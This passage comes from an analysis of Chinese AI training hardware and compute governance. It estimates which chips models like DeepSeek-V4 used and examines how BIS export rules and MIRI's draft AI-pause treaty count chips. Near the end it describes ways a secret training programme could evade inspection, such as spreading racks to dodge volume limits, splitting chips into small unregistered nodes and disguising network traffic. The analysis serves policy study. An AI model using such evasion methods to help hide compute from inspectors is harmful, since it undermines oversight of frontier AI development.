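| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41 days | 34–42 days | 10–18 days |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 160 days | 131–164 days | 39–72 days |

DeepSeek could therefore have pre-trained V4-Pro on its old H800 cluster in a little over five months, or on 10,000 H20s in about the same time. The largest Chinese internet companies had ordered 1.3 million H20s by early 2025, so they could have built a cluster of 10,000. A model like V4 doesn't prove that its developer had flagship chips, and it can't confirm the estimated speed of an H20 either.

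V3 limited each token to four servers, and DeepSeek dropped that limit in V4. This may reflect a change of hardware, since the limit would matter less in a GB300 system, where NVLink connects 72 chips. But V4-Flash also lacks the limit, and its fingerprint matches chips whose servers connect only eight. DeepSeek also redesigned how it splits the model across chips, which may be why it dropped the limit.

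### What the choice of flagships reveals

If H20s and gaming cards were nearly as good for training, companies would have had little reason to accept the expense and legal risk of buying Blackwell chips. Unemployment Labs estimates the cost at roughly $70,000 per chip, based on press reports about a large installation in Malaysia for ByteDance. That price is 5.7 times that of an H20, but a GB300 does 16 to 17 times as much work on a model like V3. The buyer gets nearly three times as much training compute per dollar, even if the $70,000 includes some of the surrounding equipment and the H20's price doesn't.

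However, both governments' restrictions on H20 sales limited this choice. A company that wanted thousands more chips in 2026 may have found Blackwell systems abroad easier to get than new H20s at home.

Ant Group is the most informative case because it already operated very large H20 clusters. The fingerprints suggest that it still started training Ling-3.0-flash on full-strength Hopper chips and Ling-3.1-flash on Blackwell. It may have needed its H20s for serving users, which they do relatively well. Either way, its choices fit the estimate that an H20 is a poor substitute for a flagship chip in pre-training.

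#### Why sales are a poor guide

Chinese policy distorts the sales figures for these chips. AsiaOne reports that Beijing has restricted imports even of the full-strength H200 to reduce dependence on American technology. According to ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026), China had already turned away most H200s before Nvidia stopped shipping them, although its large technology companies still wanted Nvidia hardware.

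Chinese demand appears to have moved abroad. ServerNews cites a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that new US rules on foreign data centres serving Chinese customers will cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in revenue next year. Licensed Hopper sales to China were about $10 billion a year before they stopped. The forecast may prove wrong, but it suggests that Chinese companies were spending several times as much on access to chips outside China as on chips imported under licence.

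Weak H20 or H200 sales are not evidence that the chips are useless for training. Large orders don't prove that the chips are useful for it either, since buyers may want them for running finished models.

### How far behind the models are

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the best American models by about three to six months. It bases this on reasoning tests, in which V4-Pro did better than OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but slightly worse than GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. V4-Pro also trailed Gemini on knowledge tests. The comparison dates from V4's release and covers only public models, so the gap to American laboratories' internal models was probably wider.

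The gap in training compute is much larger than a lag of three to six months would suggest. V4-Pro's pre-training used about a fiftieth of the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, which was released nine months earlier. Counting V4's reinforcement learning would narrow this gap somewhat. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, American developers' compute grows by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.2 in three to six months.

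The developers have given some signs of a chip shortage. DeepSeek attributed the size of its V3 cluster partly to policy and regulation. Wu and colleagues found job advertisements from Moonshot for staff to procure cloud computing and data centres, from MiniMax for staff to build its own data centres, and from DeepSeek for staff at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. These advertisements are weak evidence of a shortage, because a fast-growing company with plenty of chips would also need such staff.

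### Does a good model mean that the controls cost little?

Even if Chinese companies make excellent models under export controls, the controls may still have held them back considerably. We could conclude otherwise only if the companies had used the restricted hardware and their results depended mainly on compute. A good model could have several other explanations.

**Better algorithms** let a developer do more with the same chips. V4-Flash took about a quarter fewer operations to pre-train than V3, yet in DeepSeek's tests its base model beats that of the later V3.2 on most benchmarks. When the text is a million tokens long, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations V3.2 does to produce the next token. A company with more compute can use these improvements too, and DeepSeek publishes many of its methods.

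**Learning from other models' outputs** can replace some of the expensive work of finding good training examples. TBPN Digest reports that some analysts think Chinese laboratories closed the gap this way, but it gives no measurement of the effect. DeepSeek's report describes a distillation step in which the teachers are specialist models that DeepSeek trained itself, so this step is not an admission that it learned from other developers' models.

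There is now strong evidence that China has undisclosed chips, so an inventory based on legal sales may miss a large part of the stock. Сизов cites an Epoch AI estimate that about two million advanced chips reached China in 2024 and 2025 through schemes that hid their destination.

Smaller training runs also explain a lot. The Blackwell clusters in DePue's estimates have 500 to 3,000 chips each, and a company can assemble that many even during a national shortage.

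#### The case that they cost little

Moonshot was still releasing competitive models trained on H800s in January 2026, more than two years after the US stopped their sale. A skilled team loses very little performance to the H800's slower links, so the first round of controls barely reduced the compute available from each chip. When the companies wanted faster chips, they got Blackwell. Unemployment Labs estimates that the chips for all five Blackwell training runs cost a little over half a billion dollars in total, which large technology companies and well-funded start-ups can afford.

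Gupta and colleagues described the controls as permeable in 2024, and the fingerprints support that description. If the controls were meant to keep China from having models within a few months of the frontier, they have failed, whether the companies succeeded through software or through access to flagship chips.

#### The case that they cost a lot

None of these models shows that a team can reach the frontier on the chips the rules were designed to leave available. The leading developers used H800s bought before the 2023 rule, other full-strength Hopper chips, or Blackwell chips. They seem to have preferred flagship chips, which suggests that the H20 and gaming cards were a real handicap.

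Limited access to flagship chips can also hold a developer back substantially even when its released models are only slightly behind. A developer that follows others can keep the gap small because it knows which approaches work and can learn from published research and the leaders' models. Trying new ideas takes many experiments, most of which fail and never appear in a model's reported compute. Serving a model to millions of users takes still more chips. With as many flagship chips as its American rivals, DeepSeek might have combined its efficient methods with a training run 50 times as large.

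#### Which reading fits the evidence

The first argument is persuasive that the controls failed to prevent good models, and the second that they affected the amount of compute. Both can be true, because a country can have several excellent models and still be able to train far fewer, or much smaller ones, than it could have without the controls. No one can observe what the same companies would have built with unrestricted access, so the models alone can't show how large that loss was.

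Benchmark scores are almost no help in estimating the value of an individual chip. V3 supports the H800 estimate because DeepSeek published the chip count and processing speed along with the model. A similar disclosure for a large model trained on H20s would test the estimate that an H20 is worth a fifth to a quarter of an H800, but no developer is known to have made one.

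## How export rules and draft treaties count these chips

A rule that limits the size of clusters has to use one number that exporters and inspectors can work out from a list of chips. This makes it simpler than an analyst's assessment, which can consider what a cluster is training and how fast its network is. Current and proposed rules add up TPP, 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic, or memory, and a weak chip counts for much more under some of these measures than under others.

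### Adding up TPP

Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries, and until November 2026 US law did not treat this as an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces that position to a 2009 BIS opinion on cloud computing.

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute (more than 12,000,000 TPP) to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS reviews applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops.

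The limit works out to about 760 H100s or H800s, 5,070 H20s, 2,550 RTX 4090Ds or 200 GB300s. At the speed DeepSeek achieved, 760 H800s would need nearly five months to pre-train a model like V3, so the rule allows training on that scale. The Blackwell clusters behind the newest Chinese models have an estimated 500 to 3,000 chips each, and all of them would exceed the limit.

Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies to the total across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads over a network, so splitting the work between sites does not avoid the rule. The limit also applies when a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving the chips.

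#### Do H20s and 4090Ds count?

The figures for the H20 and the 4090D may be theoretical, because the rule covers chips and computers in two of BIS's control categories, 3A090 and 4A090, and some related items. According to the Institute for Progress, the H20 falls into the less restricted categories 3A991 or 4A994. The 4090D is also below the threshold for a single chip. A foreign data centre with any number of H20s and no other chips could apparently serve Chinese customers without reaching this limit.

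The ordinary RTX 4090 is above the single-chip threshold, so it counts toward the limit, and about 2,270 of them reach it. The slightly slower 4090D may not count.

A data centre with both controlled and uncontrolled chips is a harder case. If 700 H100s and 1,000 H20s serve Chinese customers, the H100s provide 11.1 million TPP and the H20s 2.4 million. The total is over the limit only if the H20s count.

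Two earlier provisions did not count weaker chips. One, which CustomsMobile reproduces, measured a company's computing power by adding up only chips that "meet or exceed" the main control threshold. The other capped how much a buyer could receive each year, and BIS counted only controlled items eligible for that scheme toward the cap. Export Compliance Daily reported that the cap was 26.9 million TPP, which is more than twice the new limit.

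Both precedents are weak because they belonged to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded. The new limit also concerns the compute a data centre provides, and an H20 provides compute whatever its category. Morrison Foerster says the method for calculating the total is a key issue for companies to raise with BIS before comments close on 19 January 2027. Until BIS clarifies the method, a cautious operator should count every chip, while an analyst estimating what Chinese customers can rent should allow for uncontrolled chips on top of the 12 million.

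If H20s do count, the limit allows a third to two thirds more pre-training with H20s than with H800s. About 5,070 H20s have the same TPP as 760 H800s but can do as much pre-training as 1,010 to 1,270 H800s.

### Counting 32-bit arithmetic

The older rule on supercomputers is based on 64-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, which AI training hardly uses. It defines a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaFLOPS (100,000 TFLOPS) in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 petaFLOPS in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). BIS requires a licence to send even fairly weak chips, including the H20, to such a system in China.

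The Institute for Progress calculates that about 2,700 H20s reach the limit. It uses each chip's 74 TFLOPS in TF32, an Nvidia format with the range of a 32-bit number but 10 mantissa bits instead of 23. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, an H20 performs at 44 TFLOPS, so it takes about 4,550 chips to reach the limit.

The choice of format matters far more for the H800, which Nvidia rates at a peak of about 495 TFLOPS in TF32 and 67 in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s therefore total about 1,000 petaFLOPS in TF32, five times the limit, but 137 petaFLOPS in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which is below the limit. The institute's view that DeepSeek's cluster probably broke the rule depends on counting TF32 as 32-bit arithmetic.

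Its argument about the H20 depends less on the number format. To stay below the limit, Chinese companies would have to split the 1.3 million H20s they had ordered by early 2025 into almost 500 separate clusters if performance is counted in TF32, or about 290 if it is counted in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and neither is a plausible way to build data centres. The government's letter to Nvidia that April also cited supercomputers, which suggests that officials thought large H20 clusters would qualify as supercomputers.

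If TF32 counts, the measure ranks chips sensibly, because all the chips compared here run TF32 at half their BF16 speed. If only ordinary 32-bit arithmetic counts, an RTX 4090D, at about 73 TFLOPS, ranks above an H100 and just below a B300, which reaches about 75. The 64-bit test is even worse, because Nvidia cut the B300 to little more than 1 TFLOPS in that format, so a cluster would need around 80,000 of them to reach 100 petaFLOPS. Chip designers can make such cuts without slowing training.

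The space limit is also easy to avoid. The institute estimates that 2,700 H20s and the aisles between them would fill about 15,300 cubic feet. An operator could stay below 200 petaFLOPS in any 41,600 cubic feet by giving each rack 2.7 times as much space. This would require a larger building, but training would hardly slow down, because an extra 100 metres of optical cable delays a signal by only about half a microsecond.

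### Adding memory to a draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, published a draft international agreement in November 2025 to halt the development of superhuman AI. The agreement would require owners to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, so that a coalition led by the United States and China could monitor it. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, work together over a network, or have connections between servers that total more than 25 gigabits per second.

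The draft expresses the limit as either 15,840 TFLOPS or 253,440 TPP. The two figures allow the same number of H100s but different numbers of some other chips. In BF16, 107 RTX 4090Ds come close to 15,840 TFLOPS, but only 53 fit under the TPP limit. For the B300, the numbers are seven and four. A treaty with both figures would need to specify which one applies.

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes a second test, under which owners would have to register any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the total for 16 H100s. The proposal responds to the risk that someone could break the agreement by placing small groups of chips, each below the agreement's existing limit, at many sites and connecting them over the internet. Each site, or node, would train on its own share of the text and exchange updates with the others. The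 draft already forbids this, but inspectors who found one node might be unable to prove that it was part of a network.

The table shows how many chips an owner could keep in one place without registering them.

| Chip | Limit of 253,440 TPP | Limit of 1,280 GB |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H800 | 16 | 16 |
| H200 | 16 | 9 |
| H20 | 107 | 13 |
| RTX 4090D, 24 GB | 53 | 53 |
| RTX 4090D, rebuilt with 48 GB | 53 | 26 |
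| RTX 5090D, 32 GB | 53 | 40 |
| B300 | 4 | 4 |

The H20 is affected most. Under the arithmetic test alone, one node could have 107 H20s with a total of 10.3 TB of memory, only slightly less than DeepSeek-V3's training state requires. Under the 16-byte rule, a node with 1,280 GB is limited to a model of about 80 billion parameters, unless it keeps some of the training state outside the chips or shares one copy of the model with other nodes over slow links.

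The choice of test also changes how many nodes a developer would have to hide. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would fill 128 nodes of 16 chips each. Matching them takes 8,000 to 10,000 of the weaker H20s, which would fit into 77 to 96 nodes under the arithmetic test, fewer than the H800s need. Under the memory test, the same H20s would need 630 to 790 nodes. These figures ignore the time lost to slow internet connections. In MIRI's own simulation, which extrapolates from published experiments to much larger networks, the memory test multiplies the number of nodes by five and nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model.

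The memory test doesn't change how many ordinary 4090Ds are allowed, because the TPP limit also allows at most 53. It halves the number of rebuilt cards allowed, so inspectors would have to check each card's actual memory. Fifty cards listed as "RTX 4090D" in an inventory could have 1,200 GB of memory in total if they are ordinary, or 2,400 GB if they are rebuilt.

MIRI's definition refers to "accelerator memory", but its explanation mentions "high-bandwidth memory", a type of stacked memory found in data-centre chips. Gaming cards use a different type, so a treaty that counted only high-bandwidth memory would exempt them from the test.

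Neither wording covers a server's main memory. RoundPipe, described earlier, uses main memory to train models with up to about 40 billion parameters on eight 24 GB cards, which have 192 GB in total. Adding main memory would let a node train a much larger model, and the added memory wouldn't count toward the 1,280 GB limit.

### Which chips each measure gets wrong

The next table compares how much each chip counts relative to an H800 with how much pre-training it can do.

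| Chip | Usable compute | TPP | TF32 | Ordinary 32-bit | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 20–25% | 15% | 15% | 66% | 120% |
| RTX 4090D, 24 GB | 21–24% dense, 12% at most for V3's design | 30% | 15% | 110% | 30% |
| RTX 4090D, 48 GB | 5 to 20% more than the 24 GB card | 30% | 15% | 110% | 60% |
| B300 | 230% | 341% | 227% | 112% | 360% |

TPP undercounts the H20 by 25 to 40% in pre-training. It undercounts the chip more for rollouts, where an H20 can do 40 to 95% of an H800's work. It overcounts gaming cards, giving a 4090D twice the weight of an H20 although the 4090D is at best about equal to it in training. TPP also overcounts the B300, but not the GB300. The GB300 counts as 3.8 H800s and did the work of 4.1 in Nvidia's tests, mostly because of links that TPP doesn't measure.

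TF32 comes closest for the B300 and is no worse than TPP for the H20. It undercounts 4090Ds in small clusters that train dense models, and probably overcounts them in large clusters that train MoE models.

Memory is a poor measure of training speed. A site with 14 H20s would have to register, even though it can do only about as much pre-training as three H800s. A memory test makes more sense as a limit on the size of model a hidden node can hold, which is how MIRI uses it, but it would also require registration of many small, low-risk clusters.

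Another option is to count total memory bandwidth, which BIS already limits for single chips. An H20 would then count as about 120% of an H800, close to its relative value for rollouts with long answers. A rebuilt gaming card would count the same as the original, because the rebuild does not make the memory faster.

### What weaker chips do to concealment

In the earlier example of 10²⁶ operations in 120 days, the 150,000 H20s would draw about 160 MW, more than four times the power of the 27,200 H800s that could do the same work. With the Institute for Progress's assumed rack layout, the H20s would fill nearly 4,700 racks and 11,000 square metres of floor, compared with 850 racks and 2,000 square metres for the H800s.

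It would also need more staff. At the failure rate assumed in that example, technicians or their software would have to handle about 70 interruptions a day on the H20s and 13 on the H800s. Each additional supplier or technician could reveal the project.

A programme can avoid much of this by training more slowly. If it used 27,200 H20s, the same number as in the H800 cluster, training would take about 16 months instead of four, but the cluster would draw only about 29 MW. Weaker chips therefore make a secret programme either larger or slower, and a slower one gives inspectors more time to find it.

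Large purchases also show up in trade data. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) point out in *No Red Flags* that China records server imports from Taiwan worth 75 times what Taiwan reports exporting to China. China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it ships them, so the gap reveals servers that arrived through other countries. Some are ordinary servers, but shipments from Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which suggests AI hardware. The total is at least $11 billion in 2026.

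Weaker chips stand out less in such data. The chips in an eight-H20 server cost about $98,000, so the server's price is closer to that of an ordinary server. Gaming cards are even harder to notice because shops sell them in large numbers to gamers.

Noticing chips in trade data is also much easier than finding a particular cluster. SemiAnalysis, which published the trade analysis, estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. One 160 MW site would not stand out among that much AI hardware. If a treaty required every large cluster to be registered, an unregistered site of that size would be much harder to explain.

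Splitting the chips among small nodes makes each site less visible but creates more sites. A node with 107 H20s draws about 114 kW with its supporting equipment, while one with 13 draws 14 kW, which many commercial buildings could supply. If each node had a 0.5% chance of discovery in a year, inspectors would have a 32 to 38% chance of finding at least one of the 77 to 96 large nodes, and an over 95% chance of finding at least one of the 630 to 790 small ones. MIRI expects a frontier-scale network to need tens of thousands of nodes, with technicians visiting each one. Finding one node would not necessarily expose the others, because its owner could claim that the node worked alone and use misleading internet traffic to hide its connections.
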